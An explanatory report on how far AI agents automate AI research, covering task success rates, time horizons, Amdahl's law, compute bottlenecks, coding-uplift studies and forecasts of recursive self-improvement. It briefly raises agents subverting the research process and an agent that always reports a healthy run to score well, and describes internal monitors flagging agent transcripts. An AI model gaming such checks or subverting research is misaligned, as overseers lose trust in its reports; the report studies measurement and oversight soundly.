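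In November, Naam put OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, after raising it to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. He put Google's at about nine minutes. Google had published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released its Gemini Argon model. OpenAI had changed its method since September, so his two OpenAI figures don't show a trend.

METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about three hours. Part of the gap between METR's figures and the companies' arises because they measure different people's time. Naam accepts that an expert may need only a tenth of the time METR uses in its figures. But forecasters have also inferred horizons for newer models from their benchmark scores, and he calculates that these are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap is smaller at 50% success, where Mythos Preview's horizon of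 at least 16 hours is about seven times the value implied for OpenAI's agents in October. This is still well above the factor of two or three that Greenblatt had estimated for ordinary work inside AI companies, though the models and the tasks differ.

The relevant horizon depends on how the AI is used. Naam is arguing against fully autonomous self-improvement, in which an AI would have to complete many research tasks in a row without a person to catch its failures. A 15-minute horizon at 80% is a serious obstacle to that. A researcher who redoes failed tasks herself gains from any rise in the success rate. Delegating a three-hour task saved her time only if writing the instructions and checking the result took less than 41 minutes at March's success rate of 23%, or less than 83 minutes at October's 46%.

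### What researchers hand over and what they keep

OpenAI's agents do far better at some kinds of work than at others. The table combines success rates from OpenAI's November report with other figures from the report that appear in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success rate of OpenAI's agents |
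|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

OpenAI's agents did more than twice as well at monitoring runs as at launching them, though the five tests for delegating a task suggested that launching a run would be easy to hand over and monitoring a large one would be hard.

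One possible reason is that launching a run on a company's own cluster depends on many local details, and a single wrong setting makes it fail. Monitoring may also be easy to get right most of the time. If nothing is wrong in four out of five checks, an agent that always reports a healthy run is right 80% of the time but catches no faults. To judge whether agents can monitor an expensive run, a company would need to know what share of the faults they caught.

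The low rate for inference code is another reason for caution. Optimising a small, separate program passes all five tests, but code that serves a model to millions of people has to work with many other systems. Udinmwen also passes on a warning that work that seems finished can contain errors.

OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by the categories in Epoch AI's task list. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January 2026, and by August technical help and monitoring had grown noticeably. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a very small share of the agents' output. Like lines of code, the amount of text can understate important work, since a decision to drop a project may take one sentence. But OpenAI also states that people set its research priorities, judge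 ideas and results, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

Researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, Infobae reports that pretraining researchers developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was the researcher's own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These accounts are recollections from the people whose contribution is in question, and an idea that emerges in conversation is hard to credit to either the researcher or Codex.

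Anthropic tested how well Claude models judge what to do next in a research project. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction, showed the models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude that could see how the session ended then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

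The test favoured the models because the researcher had gone wrong at every moment chosen. When Anthropic repeated it on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Together, the results suggest that a model could offer a useful second opinion and save a researcher from some detours. They don't justify letting the model overrule her, because nobody knows at the time whether her next step is a good one.

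### What outsiders would need to see

Companies chose all of these measures themselves and, for the most part, calculated them from private records. Chan and colleagues propose a wider set for companies to track. They stress that the measures work best in combination, because no single one follows automation or its effects perfectly. For the question of how much research AI does, the most useful include:

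- how researchers divide their time between tasks
- how many researchers a company employs
- how it divides its computing power between uses
- what share of research spending goes on capital, such as computing, instead of staff

The largest gap in the published figures is data on how researchers spend their time. If agents had taken over half of all debugging, researchers should spend fewer hours debugging and more on something else, perhaps checking the agents' work. Neither the share of code that AI writes nor its success rate on tasks shows this change. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations build time-tracking software to collect this data, though such tracking raises privacy problems.

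Spending is easier to measure, and OpenAI has published some figures. In October, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent usage a day at the prices customers pay, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower, so these amounts can't be compared directly with salaries.

A second group of measures concerns whether people still understand and control the work. Chan and colleagues want companies to track the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, what agents have permission to do, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process. They also recommend checking finished work for errors that human reviewers missed.

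According to figures Anthropic has released, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. Raj reports that automatic monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions. The monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passed about 50 of them to people. An outsider can't tell from these figures whether the agents rarely do anything wrong or the monitors miss most of what they do wrong. To find out, a company could plant known violations among the transcripts and count how many reach a person.

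Because some of this information is commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. OpenAI says the law should require AI companies to track and publicly report signs that AI is accelerating its own development. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic wants other companies to reproduce its index, with outside validation.

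During its 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR saw internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, but it did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low, but its own view was that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

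Anthropic then redacted most of METR's best evidence. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other developers how to go faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and says Anthropic should match OpenAI's more detailed charts. McCandlish's concern is somewhat reasonable for a training method, but it is harder to see how another company could copy anything from the hours researchers spend on each kind of task.

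Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own employees. These evaluators could rate a random sample of the work behind the index by hand and ask the researchers involved how much of it they had directed, corrected or redone.

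## Does automating parts of research speed up the whole?

Even if a company knows exactly how much of its research AI does, it may not know how much sooner its next model will be ready. Suppose agents write all the code for the sparse-attention project in an afternoon instead of a week, but the training runs still take three weeks. The researcher gets her answer only a few days earlier, however good the agents are. A rule from computer science gives a first estimate of the gain.

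### Amdahl's law

The rule bears the name of Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, and it concerns what happens when one part of a process gets faster and the rest does not. Let a project take 1 unit of time, and let *s* be the share of that time that goes on work AI can speed up. If AI makes that work *k* times faster, it takes *s/k*, while everything else still takes 1 − *s*. The new total is (1 − *s*) + *s/k*, so the whole project becomes

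1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s/k*)

times faster.

Suppose a researcher spends half of a 160-hour month coding, and AI makes coding ten times faster. The 80 hours of coding shrink to 8, so the month's work takes 88 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. If coding takes 80% of the month, 128 hours shrink to 12.8 and the total falls to about 45 hours, a speed-up of about 3.6 times.

Even if coding took no time, the overall speed-up would be only 2x in the first case and 5x in the second, because the remaining work would still take 80 and 32 hours. Once AI is ten times faster at half the work, making it even faster adds little compared with extending it to more of the work.

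The right value of *k* is usually far below the agent's working speed, because the researcher has to write instructions, check results and redo failures. In the earlier example of delegating 160 hours of routine work in two-hour pieces, she spent 44 hours at METR's success rates for Claude Mythos Preview, which makes *k* about 3.6, and 106 hours at the rate OpenAI estimated for its own research tasks, which makes it about 1.5. If routine work takes half her time, as some of Owen's interviewees implied, she gets through all her work 1.6 times as fast in the first case and 1.2 times as fast in the second.

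The formula also assumes that tasks are done one after another. If a training run takes ten days and the researcher needs six days to prepare the next one, she can prepare it while the first one runs. An agent that cuts the six days to one saves no time, because the chips are busy until day ten. But if she can't continue until she sees the result of a quick test, faster coding shortens every cycle, which is why Paleka wants to automate the feedback loop first.

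### Spending less on cheap work and doing more of it

Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of each task is fixed. If code became easier to produce, a real team would write more of it and move some people and money to whatever was now slowing the team down. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones offers a model that allows for this. It treats research as a large set of tasks, each performed by either people or machines. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

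In the model, progress is a kind of average of the output of all the tasks, and the parameter θ (theta) sets which kind. With an ordinary average (θ = 1), very high output on one task can make up for low output on another. A lower θ means stronger bottlenecks, with the weakest tasks limiting progress more. At θ = −1 the average is the harmonic mean, which Amdahl's law also uses to combine the speeds of the parts.

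Suppose a team spends half its budget on coding, and AI makes each piece of code ten times cheaper. At θ = −1, the team does best by producing 4.8 times as much code, which still cuts coding to 24% of the budget. The savings pay for 1.5 times as much of everything else. Progress becomes 2.3 times faster, compared with 1.8 times under Amdahl's law. In general, if work that takes a share *s* of spending becomes *k* times cheaper, the speed-up at θ = −1 is 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/√*k*)².

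| Share of the work that AI improves | Improvement in that work | Speed-up under Amdahl's law | Speed-up in Jones's model (θ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 times | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| A third | unlimited | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 50% | unlimited | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | unlimited | 5 | 25 |

The third row is one of Jones's own examples. If machines that take a third of the budget become infinitely good, the delay they caused disappears, which makes research 1.5 times faster. Their third of the budget can also go to the other tasks, which then get 1.5 times as much money. Together, the two effects make research 2.25 times faster.

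The larger figures depend on a team being able to buy more of the scarce input. Jones takes wages and equipment prices as given, which is reasonable for one laboratory but less so for several AI companies bidding for the same chips and few hundred researchers. A team also can't easily train a good programmer to judge which experiments to run. Where a team can neither buy more of the scarce input nor retrain people to supply it, Amdahl's lower figures are the better guide.

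The value of θ matters a great deal, but the evidence on it is indirect. Jones cites an earlier study he co-wrote that estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, with a median of about −1. That study looked at variation among the people on a team, not among machines. He also points out that his computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet progress in economics has not sped up to match.

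In his model, the number of tasks AI takes over matters more than how well it does each. Suppose machines account for a third of spending and people still do half of all research tasks. At θ = −1, making research ten times faster would require AI to take over roughly half of the human tasks, even if machines became infinitely productive. If AI took over 60% of the human tasks, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive, and if it took over 80%, about ten times. On these numbers, partial automation could make research two or three times faster fairly early, but ten times faster only after people had handed over most of their work.

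Automation can also create work, which reduces the speed-up. Suppose AI makes half of a project ten times faster, but people need a tenth of the project's original time to check the results. The speed-up falls from 1.8 to 1 / (0.5 + 0.05 + 0.1), or about 1.5. If the checks took 45% of the original time, the team would save no time. Jones expects laboratories to add such checks wherever one mistake can ruin the result, and he thinks AI systems able to verify their own work could take over a larger share of tasks.

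### Do experiments or engineers limit progress?

The largest dispute about bottlenecks in AI research concerns computing power. An AI company needs chips to test an idea, and an agent that writes the code in ten minutes doesn't shorten a week of training. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for R&D in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models it released. We can't tell from this estimate how much faster OpenAI would have progressed with more engineers and the same chips.

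In March 2024, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, put a version of that question to five current or former employees of leading AI companies for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). They imagined that 30 digital copies replaced each person at their company, and that each copy could think 30 times as fast as a human. The company would then have 900 times as much mental work. Its computing power for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate, and it would have enough extra chips to run the copies.

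The researchers estimated that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster, and stressed how unsure they were. Most thought the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already queuing for chips, so more thinking would not help enormously.

At the low end of that range, if 900 times as much thinking only doubles the pace, Amdahl's law implies that something other than thinking takes up about half of the time. At the high end, if the pace becomes 20 times faster, everything else takes up only about 5%. Forethought asked only five people, whom it found through its own professional contacts and considers most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. It also asked about full automation, and in a partly automated company, the work that people still do would slow progress further.

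#### Getting more out of the same chips

Computing may not strictly limit research, because extra thinking makes each experiment more useful. Suppose a team has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, but 30 of them are wasted because of a bug or because the team chose the wrong question. If agents caught all these problems in advance, the team would get 100 useful results instead of 70, or 43% more from the same chips. If half of the experiments were also clearly hopeless after a fifth of their running time, stopping them then would free 40% of the computing.

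Forethought's interviewees disagreed about the size of these gains. One thought that avoiding misconceived experiments would save a lot. Others noted that teams try large experiments at small scale first, so large runs are rarely wasted because of bugs, and that companies already work hard to keep their chips in use. One doubted that anyone could get much better at choosing experiments, because noisy results limit how much a researcher can learn from past ones. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case choosing better could matter a lot.

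They agreed more on small experiments. These are usually limited mainly by the time it takes to write the code, so agents that code quickly could run many more of them. The claim that engineers limit progress in AI research is most convincing for small experiments, which are also where Karpathy's overnight loop and the alignment experiments by Chen and colleagues succeeded.

Whether automating parts of research speeds up the whole depends largely on whether results from small models hold for large ones. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. A team that tested it only on the older, smaller models could have dropped one of the most useful techniques of the past decade.

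Other kinds of research need few chips. The interviewees mentioned work on prompts, scaffolds and some fine-tuning, where a shortage of skilled people often limits progress more than a shortage of computing power does. Partial automation should speed up this work first. It is less clear how much that helps with the next large model, since a better scaffold can make an existing model more useful without making a new one cheaper to train.

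#### Could better software make up for a fixed supply of chips?

A second Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), covers the extreme case in which AI does all AI research and the supply of chips stops growing. Progress could then come only from software, which here includes training methods, data and model design. Better software would let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would improve the software further, but each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

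The report illustrates this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. A single AI researcher has to write 2 papers to find improvements that double the number of researchers the chips can run. If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If the second takes 3 papers and the third takes 4.5, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up.

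Which of these outcomes occurs depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of the total research effort put into it so far. When *r* is above 1, each doubling of software quality comes faster than the last. Forethought guessed from past progress in image recognition, language models and other algorithms that *r* was about 1 to 4. It lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with a fixed number of chips, because past researchers always had more computing power for experiments than their predecessors.

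Within that range, doublings could become much slower or much faster. If the first doubling takes one month and *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the next three take 2, 4 and 8 months. At *r* = 2, each takes about 70% as long as the one before, and in the model all later doublings together would take less than three months. Physical limits would stop the acceleration at some point, but nobody knows when.

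Forethought gives reasons to think that companies could partly get around the shortage of chips. More efficient training lets the same chips run more experiments. Companies can also learn some things about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. However, each increase in computing power may have made new discoveries easy to find, and these easy discoveries would run out if computing power stopped growing.

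Training time is another obstacle, since the largest models take months to train. If training became 30 times more efficient, a company could cut its runs to a third of their length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an acceleration but probably not prevent it.

All of this is about research done without people, so we can't infer from it how fast a company's research would progress while its staff still chose the experiments. The dispute over chips, however, is the same in both cases.

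#### Agents need chips too

In the interview scenario, the digital copies had free computing, but real agents run on chips that a company could use for something else. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run models on internal coding tasks had grown 100-fold in six months. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would have taken almost no computing from experiments, but a rise from 0.3% to 30% would mean that the company gave up a large part of its experiments for more coding, presumably because it thought the exchange worthwhile.

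In economic terms, the question is how easily a company can replace computing with research labour. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this in 2025, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the attempt was inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing and compare the teams' progress. This would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much more progress a team would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. If managers said that doubling the researchers alone would add 10% and doubling both would add 100%, chips would be the bottleneck. No company has published such answers.

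### What happened when software developers used AI

Studies of software developers can at least show how much AI speeds up the work that people do on computers, though their results vary widely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier controlled experiments in which developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI.

In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of what agents can do now. The developers' misjudgment is still a good reason to be cautious about surveys in which people estimate their own speed-up.

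He et al. followed one software company for much longer, analysing 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before someone merges it.) In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company sells customer-support software, so the study covers software engineering, not AI research.

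Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared this with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Developers gained only about 12% when they first adopted the tools, and the rest came as they used AI more.

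The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller changes, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The size of the effect is less certain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and people who get more done also use the tools more. Two stricter methods put the average effect at only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

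AI helped much more with new code than with old. Adopting it raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. This may partly explain why METR's developers, who worked on mature projects, gained nothing. AI researchers often write new code for a single experiment, which suggests they would gain more, but they also have to fit some of it into large programs for training models.

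#### Reviewers became the bottleneck

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests by the end, but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The load on each reviewer doubled. People reviewed more pull requests in total than before, but not enough to keep up, and the company closed most of the gap by moving review to AI systems:

| | Before AI use spread | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
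| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Even so, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than comparable ones by the same author. Amdahl's law would predict this. Writing code became faster but reviewing did not, so review took up a larger share of the time until the company let AI systems approve some changes.

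The shift to AI review caused no obvious harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures could miss slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. He and colleagues had no measure of how much the additional code was worth to customers. They treat their results as an upper bound for the industry because the company put no limit on AI use and had many new repositories.

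*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports similar evidence from the repositories of 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. By the end of the period studied, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI-written code. People typically reviewed a smaller share of these than of the others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap vanished when the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor produced, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with what reviewers think of AI-written code. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request.

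Thin code review is riskier for research teams than it was for the software company, because customers usually complain when a product breaks, whereas an experiment with a subtle bug produces a plausible number that a team may act on. A laboratory that reviewed less code could run experiments faster but progress more slowly if enough results were wrong.

### From faster staff to faster progress

Productivity figures from inside AI research are mostly self-reported. Staff at Anthropic estimated in April 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey the following month estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author works at METR, consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. They add that research speeds up less than the people doing it, because research needs more than labour.

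METR estimates that progress at Anthropic became 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, which is the closest thing to a measurement of the whole. That estimate and the fourfold increase in staff productivity could both be right. If nothing else had changed, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.9 when staff work accounted for 63% of the time that progress took. This is only a consistency check, since both numbers are uncertain and Anthropic's computing power and staff changed over the same period. But it shows how a large gain in individual productivity can lead to a much smaller speed-up for the company.

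#### Does the acceleration feed itself?

A speed-up of 1.9 times might stay at that level, or it might produce better models that raise it further. Cunningham and colleagues look for the point at which AI progress would keep accelerating even if a company stopped adding researchers and chips. They measure progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on it than Opus 4.7.

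Their calculation follows one extra point around the loop:

1. A model that scores one point higher makes research more productive by some percentage. This is the number they know least about.
2. More productive research finds better algorithms. They assume that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient, because both have roughly tripled each year.
3. More efficient algorithms produce a more capable model. Data on earlier models suggest that a gain of about 15% in efficiency is worth one point.

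If one point makes research 15% more productive, it leads to about one more point, which leads to another, so the acceleration sustains itself. If the productivity gain is smaller, each round adds less than the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, which scored 16 points lower. At that time there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. If Anthropic's staff have since become four times as productive, the gain is about 9% per point. To reach the threshold of 15% per point, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

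At 9%, one extra point leads to about 0.6 of a further point, which leads to about 0.35 of a point, and so on, for a total of roughly 2.4 points. The loop would then more than double the effect of any improvement, but each round would add less than the one before.

The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. If staff had become only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% per point, far below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate by Ho that algorithms have become ten times more efficient each year, rather than three. With that figure, and research effort still tripling, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. They call their calibration very rough. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

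A company may not notice when its AI research becomes self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this with a "reproduction number", like the one used in epidemiology, which is above 1 when each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. In this model, the number can rise above 1 before progress becomes visibly faster, and progress can also be fast while the number is below 1. Fast progress at one moment is therefore weak evidence that the research is self-sustaining. A company would learn more by measuring whether each new model adds more to research productivity than the last one did.

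Partial automation could also cause a burst of progress that fades. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case where AI can improve only some of a model's algorithms, probably those whose results are easy to check. Suppose half of the computing in a training run goes to operations that agents can optimise, and agents make those operations ten times more efficient. The run then needs 55% of the computing it needed before, a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency. Another tenfold improvement would raise the total gain only to about 2, because the operations that agents can't improve now account for nearly all the computing.

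## What do these findings imply for when AI research will be automated?

Forecasters often estimate when AI research will be automated by extrapolating METR's time horizon. They choose the length of task that an AI system must be able to complete alone, count the doublings between today's horizon and that length, and multiply by the doubling time. The length they choose depends largely on how well they think research can be split into pieces.

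### From task lengths to dates

Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to *L* hours takes log₂(*L*/16) doublings. METR's original paper found that the horizon doubled every seven months, with early signs that the doubling time had shortened to four. The table applies both rates, starting from April 2026.

| Length AI must manage alone | Doublings from 16 hours | At four months per doubling | At seven months per doubling |
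|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months, June 2027 | 24 months, April 2028 |
| A year of work (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months, August 2028 | 49 months, May 2030 |
| 100 person-years (200,000 hours) | 13.6 | 54 months, October 2030 | 95 months, March 2034 |

The longest task is 1,200 times as long as the shortest, but at the faster rate their projected dates are less than three and a half years apart. If one forecaster's required length is ten times another's, their dates differ by 13 months at the faster rate and 23 months at the slower rate.

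Both the starting point and the rate are uncertain. METR had too few long tasks to estimate the starting horizon more precisely than "at least 16 hours". If the true value were 32 hours, every date would be one doubling time earlier. A forecast for 80% reliability has to start from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about three hours, which makes the dates ten months later at the faster rate. Second-hand reports of METR's November measurements put the newest models' horizon at about a working week, which would shift the dates in the table by three months at most.

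The type of task matters more. Judging by OpenAI's success rates, its agents had a 50% horizon of only 2 hours and 13 minutes on the company's own research tasks in October 2026. If that horizon doubled every four months, it would reach a month of work in November 2028, almost a year and a half after the date in the table.

The rate of doubling could also change. Suppose the horizon's first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon then reaches a month of work after 12 months and 100 person-years after about 30, and it exceeds any length within 40. If each doubling takes 10% more time instead, the horizon reaches a month of work after 15 months and 100 person-years after 106. This small change in the trend moves the forecast for a month of work by about three months and the forecast for 100 person-years by more than six years.

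Greenblatt argues that beyond some point each doubling of task length should be easier than the last, because an agent that can notice and repair its own mistakes can keep going on a task of any length. He thinks this acceleration has already begun for software tasks that are easy to check. But Redwood Research also expects growth in computing power to start slowing within about three years, as chip production or investment reaches its limits.

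Newman doubts that later doublings get easier. He quotes an unpublished forecast that an agent able to plan, divide tasks and correct its errors would quickly move to longer projects by "applying the same skills over and over". He replies that Scalyr required skills he had not learned from Writely.

### How splitting the work changes the date

If people choose the experiments, divide up the work and combine the results, agents only have to complete pieces that take a few hours. Clark argues that many of a researcher's tasks are this short, such as cleaning data, reading it and launching experiments, and that they are within the time horizon of current models. On this view, much of the routine work can already be automated.

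Automating parts of AI research only requires agents to complete tasks of a few hours, so improving their reliability matters more than further doubling the length of tasks they can complete. Their reliability is still low, since OpenAI's agents launched training runs without help in only 35% of cases.

For full automation, AI also has to divide the project, notice when the plan is wrong and combine the pieces. The time horizon this requires depends on how much knowledge is lost when one worker hands over to another. If notes, logs and quick tests carry nearly everything the next worker needs, an AI system that could manage a month of work might run a year-long project by handing parts of it to copies of itself. If the important knowledge builds up gradually and nobody can write it down, one system has to follow the project from beginning to end. Automation of a year-long project would then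 come 14 months later at the faster rate and 25 months later at the slower.

Newman, at the far end of this scale, thinks AI will not have fully automated software engineering until it can lead projects of 100 person-years, because software that matters usually grows to about that size. Writing in late 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about two hours, he estimated that reaching this level would take roughly 16 doublings. At seven months each, they would take until early 2035, and he allowed a few more years for AI to go from succeeding half the time to full competence. At four months each, his estimate was the early 2030s. Second Thoughts warns against taking these dates too seriously, since they rest on one graph from one study.

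METR's estimates then rose from about two hours to at least 16 in roughly half a year, faster than either of his rates, though METR also changed its set of tasks in that time. But restarting his calculation from 16 hours at seven months per doubling moves the date only from early 2035 to March 2034. His forecast depends much more on the slow rate and the 100 person-years than on what models could do when he wrote.

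The reader who told Newman that research projects are short also thought that AI research, as companies practise it, would be easier to automate than software engineering. This reader expected AI to manage a medium-sized research project by 2028. Such a project takes 6 to 18 person-months, or about 1,000 to 3,000 hours. The horizon would reach that range between April and October 2028 at the faster rate. Because two or three people already share the work, a team of agents might need a horizon of only three to six months, which would bring those dates forward by four to six months. The horizon would reach the full range between late 2029 and autumn 2030 at the slower rate and without dividing the work.

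Cotra has a more everyday example of how hard it can be to combine easy tasks. In January 2026 she gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including the invitations, the food and the cake. When she graded her forecasts in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), it seemed to her that AI could do every component, but she knew of no case where it had done the whole job. Setting up an agent for one party may take more effort than it saves. That wouldn't explain why AI hasn't organised a wedding with 100 guests, which people would pay to hand over. She is sure that no AI has done this, and expects that agents' poor reliability and judgement would cause serious problems on a project of that size.

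### What each forecaster is predicting

Forecasters use "automated AI research" to mean different events. The table gives each forecaster's definition and most recent readable figure. The first two forecasts are about software engineering, which is only part of AI research.

| Forecaster | What AI must be able to do | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Newman | Lead software projects of 100 person-years | Early 2030s at the fast rate, late 2030s at the slow one |
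| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Be so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| Greenblatt, full automation | Do AI R&D so well that dismissing everyone who works on it would slow it by only about 5% | About 26% by the end of 2028 |
| Greenblatt, parity | Be worth more to AI R&D than all the people in it, compared with going back to the AI of 2020 | 30% by the end of 2028, median early 2031 |
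| Cotra, parity | Roughly the same | Median early 2030 |
| Clark | Train its own successor, as a frontier model, without people | 30% for 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | Carry out larger research projects autonomously | A target of March 2028, with no probability |

#### From a required horizon to a required speed-up

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder, the milestone in the table's second row, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had estimated that the horizon doubled every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo lowered his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

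At his new rate, the lower requirement brings his forecast forward by about six months. One impressive model led him to cut his estimate of the required task length to a third, which shows how little anyone knows about it. If 80% horizons doubled steadily every four months, starting from Mythos Preview's, they would reach a year of work in mid-2029, about a year after his median. His forecast is earlier partly because his model allows progress to accelerate.

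By August, the group considered the time horizon a weak basis for a forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead write that they don't know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They now give the most weight to coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

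Their simplest version assumes that the gain, meaning the uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. An uplift of 1 means that AI is no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

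This calculation avoids the unknown horizon but depends on the uplift, which is also hard to measure. A METR study gave a range for the uplift that METR itself considers too low. If AI made engineers 1.2 times as fast, the top of that range, the calculation would give May 2029. If the uplift were already 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the result would be September 2027. The evidence on the doubling time is weak too. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the estimated uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a median among some of the heaviest users of its coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

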